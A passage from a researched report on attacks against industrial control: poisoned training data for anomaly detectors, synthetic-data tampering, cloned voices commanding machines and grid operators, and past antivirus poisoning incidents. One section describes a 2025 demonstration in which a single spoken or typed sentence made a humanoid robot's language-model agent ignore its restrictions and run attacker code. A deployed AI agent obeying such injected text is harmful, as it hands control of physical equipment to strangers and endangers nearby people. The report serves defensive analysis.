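It also deletes good records, even from clean data, though Masakuna and colleagues report that it keeps at least 90% of them. Losing 10% of the good records in an archive the size of Ozbek's training pool would mean losing about 27,700, ten times the number of bad records at 1% contamination. If the lost records include every example of a rare but legitimate operation, such as flushing a filter, the detector may raise an alarm whenever the plant performs it. *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by giving suspicious records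 less weight during training instead of deleting them.

Filters that remove unusual records also give attackers a reason to make the poison look ordinary. In the malware study, Severi and colleagues applied an isolation forest to the 32 most important features. When the trigger used unusual values, the filter removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,500 harmless ones. When they instead built the trigger from combinations already common in harmless files, the filter caught only 204 of the 6,000 in an attack on the same classifier. This stealthier trigger was less effective, since the classifier still recognised 83% of the malware carrying it, compared with 56% for the strongest version.

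A filter can compare the rest of the data with a trusted sample, but this is only reliable if the sample is clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite tests on images in which five defences of this kind failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. Careful inspection may not prevent this, since 48 professional annotators in the same research missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were unchanged. A row of 44 sensor values is unlikely to be easier to judge by eye.

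Han and colleagues' own method also uses a few confirmed examples of poison, which a plant might obtain from an earlier incident. In tests on one image dataset, using attacks without a trigger, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues did not test it on sensor readings or network traffic.

### Training on synthetic attacks

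Some defenders generate their own attack data because real examples are scarce and, for power grids, often confidential. *Simulation of multi-stage attack and defense mechanisms in smart grids* (Sen, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that models the flow of electricity, the messages between devices, and an attacker who moves through the network in stages. The researchers checked the simulation against laboratory tests, then used its output to train intrusion detectors.

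Generative models are another source of data, since they learn from existing records and produce similar ones. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that defenders use them to add examples of rare attacks and fill in missing values. It also warns that general-purpose language models have difficulty with the links between numbers, protocols and timing in network data.

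Good synthetic data can work nearly as well as real data. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a detector trained only on synthetic traffic. Its F1 score on real test data was 0.96, a difference of 0.01 from the score of a detector trained on real traffic. Even with no attacker involved, mixing synthetic and real traffic without controlling the proportions of normal and attack records lowered the score to 0.87.

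An error in a data generator can affect every detector trained on its output. If a simulator leaves out the brief drop in pressure when a pump starts, each anomaly detector that learns from it may treat a normal start as an attack. Testing the detectors on more data from the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the drop would be missing there too.

Such errors in public network datasets can distort the results of studies that use them. The packets in these datasets came from real machines, but researchers staged the attacks and used a shared program, CICFlowMeter, to turn the packets into flows. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling problems in two popular datasets, and describes the repaired versions that other researchers later released. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*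 (2026) cites evidence that errors in one of the two original datasets substantially changed detectors' reported performance.

The other is CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the dataset in the Thales study. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that two of the dataset's attacks, one password-guessing attack and one slow denial of service, were recorded incorrectly. Both recordings contain only packets that open or reset connections, so the attacks look much alike. The Thales model often confused password guessing with denial of service even before poisoning. Spelter and colleagues suggest overlapping features as the reason, and the faulty recordings may have contributed.

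Somebody with access to the generator could also do such damage on purpose. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, tampered with the real data used to train three generators, using tables about income, law students and bank loans. When they flipped 10% of the labels, neural networks trained on the synthetic output lost about 3% of their accuracy. Flipping half the labels reduced accuracy by 44%. The recipient of synthetic data often can't check for tampering, because synthetic records are usually shared when the real ones must stay private.

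Those attacks reduced overall accuracy, which a test on a small set of real data could reveal. A backdoor that passed through a generator would be harder to notice, but the generator might not reproduce it. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary poisoning of a language model rarely carried over to other models through its synthetic text, unless the attacker designed the poison to spread. A generator of network flows may behave differently because it is built to reproduce the statistics of its source data, which can include an unusual pause that appears only in records labelled normal.

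## Can a cloned voice command a machine?

Synthetic data can also reach a system live, as speech. Some industrial machines already move in response to spoken commands, but an intruder needs a cloned voice only if the machine checks who is speaking.

### Machines that take spoken orders

Speech is an attractive way to run a machine because workers often wear gloves or have both hands full. Some speech systems only provide information. For example, a module for industrial controllers, described in Beckhoff's *TwinCAT Speech software* (2018), lets technicians ask about changed settings and hear alarm messages read aloud.

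Speech can also change what a machine does. Greenfield's *Automation via Speech Recognition* describes a Beckhoff manager at the 2019 Hannover trade fair showing how spoken instructions can raise or lower a motor's speed. Makino's *US Manufacturing Skills Gap Rising* (2018) introduced Athena, a voice assistant that can run a machine tool. A journalist who tried it for Production Machining's *Athena offers voice operated assistance for machine tools* told it to "cut wire" on a machine that cuts metal with electric sparks. According to Modern Machine Shop's *Voice activated machine interface comes to machine tools*, a mould maker in Michigan was already using Athena in its shop.

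Plastech's *Wittmann HoloVoice* describes a system whose developers defined about 1,500 phrases that an operator might use to test a production run on an injection moulding machine and then start automatic production. Researchers at Fraunhofer, a German institute for applied research, built a system that obeys orders such as "lower the arm" and "grip the workpiece". Workers can give these orders from a distance through a mobile device, Metrology News reports. Most of these accounts come from manufacturers and trade magazines, so they show that speech can move equipment but reveal little about how many plants allow it.

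In *Assessing Traditional and Deep Learning Voice Recognition Models for Reliable Control*, Kolanur, Khyadad and colleagues (2026) connected a speech recogniser to an Omron collaborative robot, a robot arm built to work beside people. They trained the recogniser on 40 AI-generated voices to identify two commands, "pick" and "place". It correctly identified 185 of 200 test recordings from the same synthetic collection, so its accuracy of about 93% measures how well synthetic voices can command it. In loud noise, accuracy fell to 84%.

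Kolanur and colleagues do not describe any check on who is speaking. Their system's vocabulary had no word for stopping the robot, and they list "emergency halt" among the commands to add later.

### From the microphone to the motor

A well-protected system would pass a spoken order through six links:

1. The *microphone* turns sound into an electrical signal, which the system digitises and filters.
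2. *Speech recognition* turns the signal into words and works out which command they express.
3. *Speaker verification* compares the voice with a sample that an authorised person recorded earlier, a step called enrolment.
4. *Anti-spoofing* looks for signs of replayed or synthetic speech.
5. A *permission check* decides whether this person may give this order while the machine is in its present state.
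6. The *action* begins when the software sends a command to the machine's controller.

Speaker verification relies on an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a voice sample. Samples from the same person should produce similar lists. Suppose each list has only two numbers and a length of 1, and the enrolled voice is (0.6, 0.8). If a new order produces (0.8, 0.6), its similarity to the enrolled voice is

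0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

A stranger whose voice produces (1, 0) scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts the first speaker and rejects the stranger. It would also accept a clone that scored 0.96, because the score measures only how similar the voices are, not whether a person produced the sound.

Many systems lack some of these links. The speech recogniser in Fraunhofer's *Intuitive machine control using speech recognition* is "not limited to a particular voice", which suits a factory where several people share a machine. Spectra's *Voice Control for Industry* describes a product in which a keyword opens the dialogue, the software recognises a command, and the message linked to that command goes to the machine's controller. The keyword prevents accidental activation but cannot replace a password. Wang and colleagues woke an Amazon Echo on every attempt with the invented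 word "ileqsar", which sounds like "Alexa".

Voice assistants often leave authorization to a separate application. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (He, Kundu and Ahamad, 2024) reports that Amazon's Alexa estimates how closely a voice matches a user's profile and passes the estimate to the application, which decides whether to act. The application can also require a PIN. At the time, voice assistants did not check whether speech came from a live person.

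*SoK: Comprehensive Security Overview, Challenges, and Future Directions of Voice-Controlled Systems* (Xu, Wu et al., 2024) assumes a trusted platform with encrypted communication. But unprotected networks are common in industrial plants, and on these an intruder could send commands directly to the controller without using a cloned voice.

### Making a clone

An attacker can clone a voice with text-to-speech, which reads a written sentence aloud in the victim's voice, or with voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words. *Deepfake Voice Command Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition Systems* (Micheletto, Orru and colleagues, 2025) uses voice conversion. The attacker records the command in their own voice, so the victim need never have spoken it. A neural network reduces the recording to a sequence of speech units that keep the sounds of the words and drop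 most of the speaker's identity. A second network, adjusted on about 90 seconds of the victim's speech, turns the units back into sound in the victim's voice. The attacker can then raise or lower the pitch.

He and colleagues used an older method that joins fragments of real speech. Each fragment, called a diphone, runs from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next. "Again" has four sounds, so it needs three diphones to join them and two more to connect the word to the silence on either side. If the victim's recordings lack a diphone, the program uses one from another speaker of the same sex. The resulting speech can work on a machine even if it sounds unnatural to a person.

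Other voice attacks work differently and need different things.

| Attack | What reaches the machine | What the attacker needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recording of the victim giving the order | A recording of that order | It cannot produce a new order |
| Clone | A new order in the victim's voice | Samples of the victim's speech | Anti-spoofing may recognise it |
| Inaudible command | Ultrasound, or a laser aimed at the microphone, that registers as speech | Equipment that can reach the microphone | It does not by itself imitate the victim |
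| Adversarial sound | Speech or music with added noise that changes the model's output | Knowledge of the model, many queries or a good substitute model | Echoes and distortion can ruin the noise |

An adversarial sound uses the same principle as the altered sensor readings in earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues report that one attack on a commercial recogniser needed up to 30,000 queries.

Audio attacks that work when a file is uploaded can fail when the file is played aloud. Wang and colleagues tested ten commands distorted so that people would struggle to understand them. When they uploaded the files, three commercial speech-to-text services each recognised nine or ten of them. When they played similar commands through a loudspeaker to five voice assistants, no assistant recognised more than two. This difference matters for cloned voices too, because several studies of cloned commands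 never played them aloud.

### Two checks on a one-word command

A cloned command must sound like the right person and be clear enough to recognise. To test both together, Micheletto and colleagues recorded 30 Italian speakers in quiet conditions giving four commands in Italian and English: confirm, accept, reject and delete. Their dataset, VocID, contains 7,200 genuine recordings and 43,200 clones. They made the clones from a male and a female starting voice, each at three pitches.

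The researchers fed the recordings into two open-source speaker verifiers, SpeechBrain and WeSpeaker, without using a microphone. The attacker knew nothing about how the verifiers worked. With thresholds set to accept 99% of genuine recordings, the verifiers also accepted about 94% of the clones.

The recordings then had to pass a check with Whisper, a general-purpose speech recogniser. Its transcript could contain only a set number of errors compared with the intended command, with each inserted, deleted or replaced letter counting as one. Transcribing "accept" as "except", for example, counted as two errors. These are the results with SpeechBrain, and WeSpeaker's were almost identical.

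| Errors allowed in the transcript | Clones accepted | Genuine commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No speech recognition | 94% | 99% |
| 0 | 38% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 54% | 72% |
| 4 | 76% | 86% |

The attacker's overall chance is a product:

chance of success = (chance that the clone passes the speaker check) × (chance that the recogniser then understands it)

If no transcription errors are allowed, 38% of the clones passed both checks. The speaker check accepted 94% of the clones, and Whisper transcribed about 40% of those without error (0.94 × 0.40 ≈ 0.38). The 40% has to be measured only on clones that passed the speaker check, because a clone that sounds more like the victim may be clearer or less clear than average.

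Speaker verification hardly reduced the attacker's chances. Most of the protection came from speech recognition, which was not designed to keep impostors out and also rejected about a third of the genuine commands, too many for use in a factory. A more accurate recogniser would make the machine easier to use but remove most of the protection. If engineers replaced Whisper with one that understood 93% of the accepted clones, the attack would succeed 0.94 × 0.93 = 87% of the time. Kolanur and colleagues reached 93% on synthetic voices, but with only two commands.

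Allowing more errors can cause one command to be mistaken for another. Changing four letters turns "reject" into "accept", so at the loosest setting in the table, a transcript of one would count as a correct transcript of the other. A real system would need to compare the transcript with every command and choose the closest.

An attacker may also get more than one try. If each of three attempts had an independent 38% chance of success, at least one would succeed 76% of the time (1 − 0.62³). The true figure is probably lower, because whatever made the first attempt fail may also affect the next two. A limit on failed attempts would help, but it would have to allow for genuine workers whose commands the recogniser got wrong.

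The quality of the victim's recordings seems to affect how well a clone works. When Micheletto and colleagues cloned people from online interviews, the verifiers accepted fewer clones, even though each clone used about two minutes of speech. The researchers suggest that background noise and overlapping voices made the clones less accurate. The VocID speakers had recorded clean samples for the study, but an attacker would have trouble collecting such samples from a plant operator unnoticed.

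### Earlier tests on commercial assistants

In 2023, Wang and colleagues cloned the voices of ten volunteers and played the clones through a loudspeaker. Every cloning method they tried could get past the research software SpeechBrain. But no clone made from a short sample, by voice conversion or an instant cloning service, activated the commercial assistants, Apple's Siri and Samsung's Bixby. Even with the best method, which could require more than 20 recordings of set sentences, at least half of the clones failed.

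Wang and colleagues suggest that Siri and Bixby resisted cloned voices because they check the owner's voice on a fixed wake-up phrase. The verifier can learn how the owner says that phrase as well as how the owner sounds in general. SpeechBrain has to work with any sentence, so it can't rely on how the owner says a particular phrase. Since SpeechBrain was also one of the two verifiers in the VocID study, that study's 94% acceptance rate may be higher than a well-designed commercial check would allow. However, cloning software has improved since 2023, so the failures against Siri and Bixby are weak evidence about clones made today.

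Alexa was easier to command because it checked the speaker only for certain private operations, such as email and purchases. He and colleagues tested an application that did use Alexa's voice matching. They created profiles for 20 speakers and spliced together nine commands for each, including one that asked Alexa to unlock a car. Alexa understood 169 of the 180 commands. For 19 of the 20 profiles, it reported its highest confidence level that the voice belonged to the user.

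Half of the commands succeeded with thirty seconds of unrelated speech, and 80% succeeded with four minutes. The cloning program was small enough to run on an infected computer near the assistant and produced all nine commands in about eight seconds.

But Alexa's matching was loose even when the voice wasn't a clone of the profile's owner. He and colleagues also tested commands in one speaker's synthetic voice against the profile of another speaker of the same sex. Alexa reported medium or high confidence in 44 of 180 such pairs. The clones' success therefore reflects lenient matching as well as good imitation. The researchers also set up the profiles with synthetic speech and sent the commands to Alexa inside the computer rather than playing them aloud.

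### Detecting synthetic speech

Anti-spoofing methods are meant to detect cloned voices that speaker verification accepts. Some look for traces that speech-generating software leaves in a recording. Others, called liveness detection, check whether the sound came from a person speaking. They can look for differences between the spectrum of a loudspeaker and that of a person, use several microphones to work out where and how the sound originated, or use ultrasound from a phone to sense the movements of speaking.

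How well liveness detection works depends on how the voice reaches the machine. If an attacker inserts a digital file after the microphone, there is no loudspeaker to detect. The system may also reject a worker's legitimate order sent by radio, because the radio plays it through a loudspeaker beside the machine.

Detectors that look for traces of cloning software have trouble with unfamiliar recordings. Micheletto and colleagues tested RawNet2, a reference detector from the 2021 ASVspoof contest for anti-spoofing methods, on VocID without adjusting it to the new speakers or cloning software. It missed 4% to 7% of the clones made from a male starting voice and 17% to 35% of those made from a female one. It also rejected 40% of the genuine recordings.

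Adding such a detector to the chain would stop more clones but also reject more genuine commands. If its errors were independent of the other two checks, the share of clones accepted with an exact transcript would fall from 38% to between 2% and 13%, depending on the starting voice and pitch. The share of genuine commands accepted would fall from 65% to 39%. Adjusting the detector to the site's own microphones and speakers would probably reduce the false rejections. RawNet2 is five years old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of the best current detectors.

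In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) judge that defenders build countermeasures largely in response to known kinds of fake speech. Some attackers now alter synthetic speech so that it passes both the anti-spoofing check and speaker verification.

Attackers can also tamper with enrolment, when the verifier learns a user's voice from recordings. In an attack called FenceSitter, the attacker hides a sound in those recordings. The sound acts as a trigger, as with the backdoors in network detectors.

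None of these studies tested whether a cloned voice can get past speaker verification and move an industrial machine. Kolanur and colleagues used a real robot but did not test impostors, and they left tests with human voices from the shop floor to future work. Micheletto and colleagues tested impostors, but without a microphone or a machine. Wang and colleagues played cloned voices aloud, but their targets were consumer devices.

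Noise in a plant might distort the clone until the machine could no longer recognize the command. It might also help the attacker by leading engineers to loosen the speaker check so that genuine workers could use the machine. He and colleagues cite background noise and distance from the microphone as reasons why voice assistants don't require a close match.

### A robot hijacked with one sentence

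A 2025 demonstration showed that an attacker can take control of a robot by speaking to it, without imitating anyone's voice. At GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security firm DARKNAVY took over a Unitree humanoid robot with a spoken command. They then used it to compromise other robots, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025).

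The robot has an on-board agent, software built on a large language model that interprets instructions and acts on them. In their talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao explain how they used one sentence to make the agent ignore its restrictions, a technique called prompt injection. They could then run their own code with full control of the robot's computer. The sentence could be typed as well as spoken, so the attack did not depend on whose voice was used.

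Besides the speech attack, Qu and colleagues found flaws in the robots' Bluetooth and long-range radio links, their video and data connection, and Unitree's cloud service. The cloud flaw let them take over any Unitree G1 humanoid connected to the internet. These are ordinary software weaknesses that an attacker can exploit silently.

Press accounts of the demonstrations tend not to distinguish clearly between these routes. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* mentions voice commands and wireless links together. In Qiao's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (2025), Qu takes control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and makes it rush at a reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao describes that attack as a remote takeover followed by direct control of the motors, and does not mention speech.

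Robots can also infect each other without speech. In September 2025, two other researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a separate Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an infected robot could scan for others within range and compromise them automatically.

A speaker check might have blocked the malicious sentence when a stranger spoke it, but not when it was typed, and it would not have fixed the radio flaws. Limiting what the agent could do would have helped against both the spoken and typed versions. Speaker verification may develop the same weakness as the agent. Kamel and colleagues describe new verifiers built on language models that process speech and text together. An attacker could hide an instruction in the audio that changes the model's decision about who is speaking.

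## Can a cloned voice command a plant operator?

A person who takes orders by voice can ask questions, notice that a request makes no sense, or hang up and call back. Power grids rely on such people every day. A dispatcher may phone a power station and tell its operator to reduce output, or radio a field crew to open a switch. In other plants, a supervisor may authorise a shutdown by phone, or a contractor may phone to request remote access to a machine.

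*B Communications*, a set of rules from the Washington State utility Snohomish PUD, makes radio the main channel for all switching. Crews use the telephone only when the radio doesn't work at the job site, and the utility records both channels. Under the industry definition quoted in the rules, an operating instruction is a command from real-time operating staff to change or preserve the state of part of the grid. Discussing options does not count as a command.

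### What reading back confirms

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards. One of them, COM-002-4, covers spoken orders. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* sets out an exchange in three steps:

1. The dispatcher gives the instruction.
2. The operator repeats it, not necessarily word for word, or asks to hear it again.
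3. The dispatcher confirms that the repetition is correct, or gives the instruction again.

The US energy regulator, FERC, approved the standard in 2015. Its order, *Communications Reliability Standards*, also lists training and a yearly check on whether staff follow the procedure.

Operators read orders back to prevent misunderstandings. Suppose a dispatcher says "open breaker fourteen" and the operator hears "forty". When the operator reads the order back, the dispatcher can catch the mistake. But if the caller is an impostor who wants breaker fourteen open, the operator repeats "fourteen" and the impostor confirms it. Both have followed the procedure correctly, and it has helped ensure that the operator heard the false order correctly.

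Nothing in COM-002-4 requires the operator to check who is speaking. It sets a minimum, so a utility can add its own identity check.

Reading back a command might still expose an attacker who plays prepared recordings, since the operator may ask something unexpected, but an attacker with a live voice changer can answer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that such software is freely available. Tom Cross of the security firm GetReal discussed its use in requests to reset login credentials, and said that a copy of his own voice had passed the best voice biometrics his team had tried.

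Data sent between control centres get more protection than speech. NERC's *Cyber Security* standard CIP-012-2 requires utilities to protect real-time monitoring data on these links against unauthorised changes, for example with encryption, but does not require them to include oral communications in their plans. Encrypting the telephone line could stop someone from altering a genuine call, but it would not stop an impostor from placing a new one.

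### Whose voice is it?

An operator who answers the phone could try to judge whether the voice is the dispatcher's, or whether it is human at all. A close match to the dispatcher's voice does not rule out a clone, whether the judge is an operator or speaker verification software. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) makes this point about the forensic examiners who compare disputed recordings for courts.

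Two large experiments tested whether listeners can recognize who is speaking. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers from two short recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning that some voices were synthetic. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 US public figures, using clones from a different commercial system.

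| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

The genuine pairs were harder to match in the second experiment because the two clips in each pair came from separate interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice varies from one occasion to another. When both clips came from the same recording, Tang and Groh's listeners answered "same" 91% of the time.

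In both experiments, listeners treated a clone much more like the real speaker than like somebody else. Tang and Groh's listeners accepted clones only 10 percentage points less often than genuine recordings. They also rejected 31% of the genuine pairs, so an operator who hung up on every voice that sounded slightly wrong would turn away many real dispatchers.

### Is it a person?

Judging whether a voice is synthetic is harder. Barrington and colleagues gave this task to a separate group of 300 listeners. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller tests with single sentences. The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game with fake speech from 138 systems.

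| Study | Listeners | Fakes caught | Real voices called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 | 42% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, repeat | 50 | 30% | 28% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 36% |

Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and background noise, cues that listeners might have used, from both the real and the synthetic clips. Müller and Choong's higher figure includes fakes from many older systems. Their players caught only 61% of the fakes from commercial services, the kind an attacker could most easily buy.

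Müller and Choong also compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Players caught 71% of fakes, about the same as the earlier 73%, but they called 36% of real voices fake, up from 27%. People had become more suspicious but no better at spotting fakes. In a control room, such suspicion could delay a genuine emergency order.

An operator who judged 1,000 genuine calls and one clone at these rates would suspect about 360 of the genuine callers and still have a 29% chance of missing the clone. Real operators would probably suspect far fewer callers, genuine or cloned, because they are not taking a test in which half the voices are fake. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool when they aren't concentrating on the voice.

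Software did better on the clips in the online game, with an accuracy of 94.5%, though such detectors have trouble with unfamiliar cloning software.

### Short orders, busy people and familiar voices

Cloned voices seem easier to detect in longer, less scripted speech. In a follow-up test with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% on scripted clips, 77% on unscripted ones and 83% on clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the test could not separate the effect of length from that of scripting. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. An operating instruction is short and uses standard wording, which makes it close to the worst case for the listener.

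A fake voice may not need to copy anyone to pass as human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had 22 people judge 16 clips of scam calls, half read by people and half by generic synthetic voices. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but the study was small and used only two human speakers. Lavan and colleagues found the opposite. Their listeners called generic synthetic voices human 41% of the time, compared with 81% for real voices.

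Operators often do several things at once. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to identify cloned newsreader voices while doing a simple memory task. The extra task did not generally make them less accurate. This result is only mildly reassuring, because a control room with dozens of alarms sounding imposes a much heavier load.

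Operators can't count on a bad line to expose a cloned voice. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026) reports that cloned speech was more intelligible than human speech in noise. A noisy radio channel might therefore hide flaws in the imitation while leaving the order clear.

Many operators have worked with the same dispatchers for years, but most listeners in these experiments were judging strangers' voices. There is little evidence on familiar voices. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and a friend's as less trustworthy than real recordings, or about as trustworthy, while 47 strangers tended to rate the clones higher. This suggests that friends notice something, though the researchers asked about impressions of the speaker and not whether the voice was fake.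 In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021) cloned the voice of a professor whom their participants knew. Even so, the participants judged the cloned voice correctly in only 37% of cases, according to Gohsen and colleagues.

### Tests with people who run infrastructure

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a US Homeland Security research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, is funding a project on deepfakes and critical infrastructure, one of two new projects it selected on cyber threats. NCITE (2024) describes three planned phases: interviews with security leaders, experiments on how well deepfakes can gain access to infrastructure and damage public trust in it, and experiments on countermeasures.

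The news so far is about training. NCITE's *Researchers Train Security Practitioners on Emerging AI* (2026) describes workshops of nearly seven hours in which security staff made simple deepfakes of their colleagues, then tried to spot the fakes by eye, by ear and with detection tools. It gives no success rates. Its total of 78 people trained also includes visitors to a separate Penn State project, which put steam plant operators in a virtual-reality copy of their plant.

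Combining the two projects would make a useful experiment. Researchers could call an operator in the simulated plant using a cloned voice and see whether the operator obeyed, questioned the order or called back. Utilities could try the same test in GridEx, the grid security exercise that NERC runs every two years.

### A hypothetical false call

In this invented scenario, three power lines supply a town that uses 120 megawatts, and each line can carry 100. One line is shut down for repairs, so the other two carry 60 megawatts each. An attacker who has cloned a dispatcher's voice calls the operator of the substation where the lines begin.

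| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The caller says a crew has found damage on the second line and orders the operator to open its breaker. | A call back to the control centre on a number the operator already has |
| 2 | The operator repeats the order and the caller confirms it. | Nothing, because the repetition is correct |
| 3 | The operator prepares to open the breaker. | A second person who checks the order against the switching plan or with the control centre |
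| 4 | The breaker opens, and the third line now carries all 120 megawatts. | An interlock that blocks the switch if the remaining line would overload |
| 5 | The third line heats up. | A real dispatcher who sees the overload and has the second line reconnected in time |
| 6 | A protective relay disconnects the third line, and the town loses power. | Nothing, although the relay has saved the line from damage |

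The second person helps only by using separate information. A colleague who listens in on the same call would hear the same convincing voice.

The interlock at step 4 would need data on the load on the other lines. A simpler, common kind of interlock stops an operator from opening an isolating switch while current is flowing, because that switch can't safely interrupt it. A breaker is built to interrupt current, so the simpler interlock would allow the order. Interlocks of this type block actions that are dangerous in themselves, and opening a breaker is usually routine.

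The attacker also has to know about the repair and act during it. With all three lines in service, opening one would leave 60 megawatts on each of the other two, and nobody in the town would notice.

### What cloning adds to an ordinary impostor

Telephone impersonation is much older than voice cloning. An attacker could make the call in the scenario without cloning software, and would need to know the line names, equipment numbers and repair schedule either way. At a large control centre with many dispatchers, an operator may not recognise the real ones, in which case any confident stranger could pass as one. Bhatti and colleagues also cite research in which people often went along with scam calls despite being suspicious.

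Cloning makes a difference when the operator treats a familiar voice as proof of identity. Replacing a different real speaker with a clone raised the share of "same person" answers from 11% to 83% in one experiment and from 26% to 59% in the other. Both experiments paired each speaker with someone broadly similar, matched by the sound of the voice in one and by age, sex and accent group in the other. An attacker of the wrong sex or with the wrong accent would be less convincing unaided, and so would gain more from a clone. A skilled mimic would gain less, but few attackers can imitate a particular dispatcher well.

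A cloned voice may also sound slightly more commanding than the original. Lavan and colleagues' listeners rated the dominance of clones at 49 out of 100, compared with 44 for real voices. The difference is small, and the listeners heard sentences about rainbows rather than commands.

A cloned voice can also mislead the investigation afterwards. COM-002-4 requires companies to keep, for at least 90 days, any voice recordings they use as evidence of compliance. A recording of an ordinary impostor would hold a stranger's voice, but a recording of a clone would seem to show the real dispatcher giving the order. *Same Speaker, Not Human* warns that cloned speech can falsely implicate the person it imitates. Call records from the control centre might clear the dispatcher, but only if someone suspects that the voice is fake.

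## What has happened outside the laboratory

Evidence of attacks outside the laboratory comes from victims, police, software companies and reporters, and its quality varies. First-hand accounts from victims or police are the strongest. A researcher's demonstration proves that an attack works, but not that criminals use it. An anonymous accusation may be right about the attack but wrong about who carried it out.

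### The printer software that looked like malware

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began treating a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small file utility as malicious. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Microsoft researchers Jia and Batchelder (2013) report that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. They traced the errors to an attack on the company's data the day before, when somebody fed its automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware.

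New malware appears too fast for people to examine every file, so antivirus companies automate much of the work and share samples. Many samples pass through VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products and sends suspicious ones to security companies. Microsoft's system classified some doctored files as disguised malware and wrote a detection rule for them. The rule also matched the clean code these files shared with real printer software.

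This was poisoning, but the poisoned software generated signatures, which are patterns to search for in a file. It was more like the worm-signature program that researchers poisoned in 2006 than an autoencoder in a water plant.

The attacks continued for months. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports about 300 doctored clean files between 6 March and 12 April, and about 2,000 junk files from the end of April to October. The junk files nearly caused another false detection. Two doctored files also turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, where a product could have scored better for flagging a harmless file.

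### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had accused it of secretly tricking rivals into flagging harmless files as malicious. They said the company had done this for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

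Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had been a victim itself. It told Reuters that in November 2012 an unknown party had manipulated it into classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam as malicious.

Nobody disputes that Kaspersky ran a public experiment in 2010 to show that rivals copied its verdicts. Reuters reported that the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal they were malicious, and that as many as 14 companies had flagged them within a week and a half. Kaspersky Lab says it uploaded 20 files, which were useless and could not have caused anybody trouble. The experiment shows that Kaspersky had a grievance against its rivals and a way to make them flag harmless files, but it does not show that the company ran a secret campaign.

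Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, had run a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and described them as clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all the products did. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone, and he questioned the timing of the story, which came as relations between Russia and the United States were worsening.

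Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer attack, and Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit. Other companies confirmed that they had received doctored files. AVG's former technology chief described about four waves a year for four years, ending in early 2013. An Avast executive suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". The attacks are well established, but the case against Kaspersky depends on two anonymous sources.

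### False spam reports and broken ransomware

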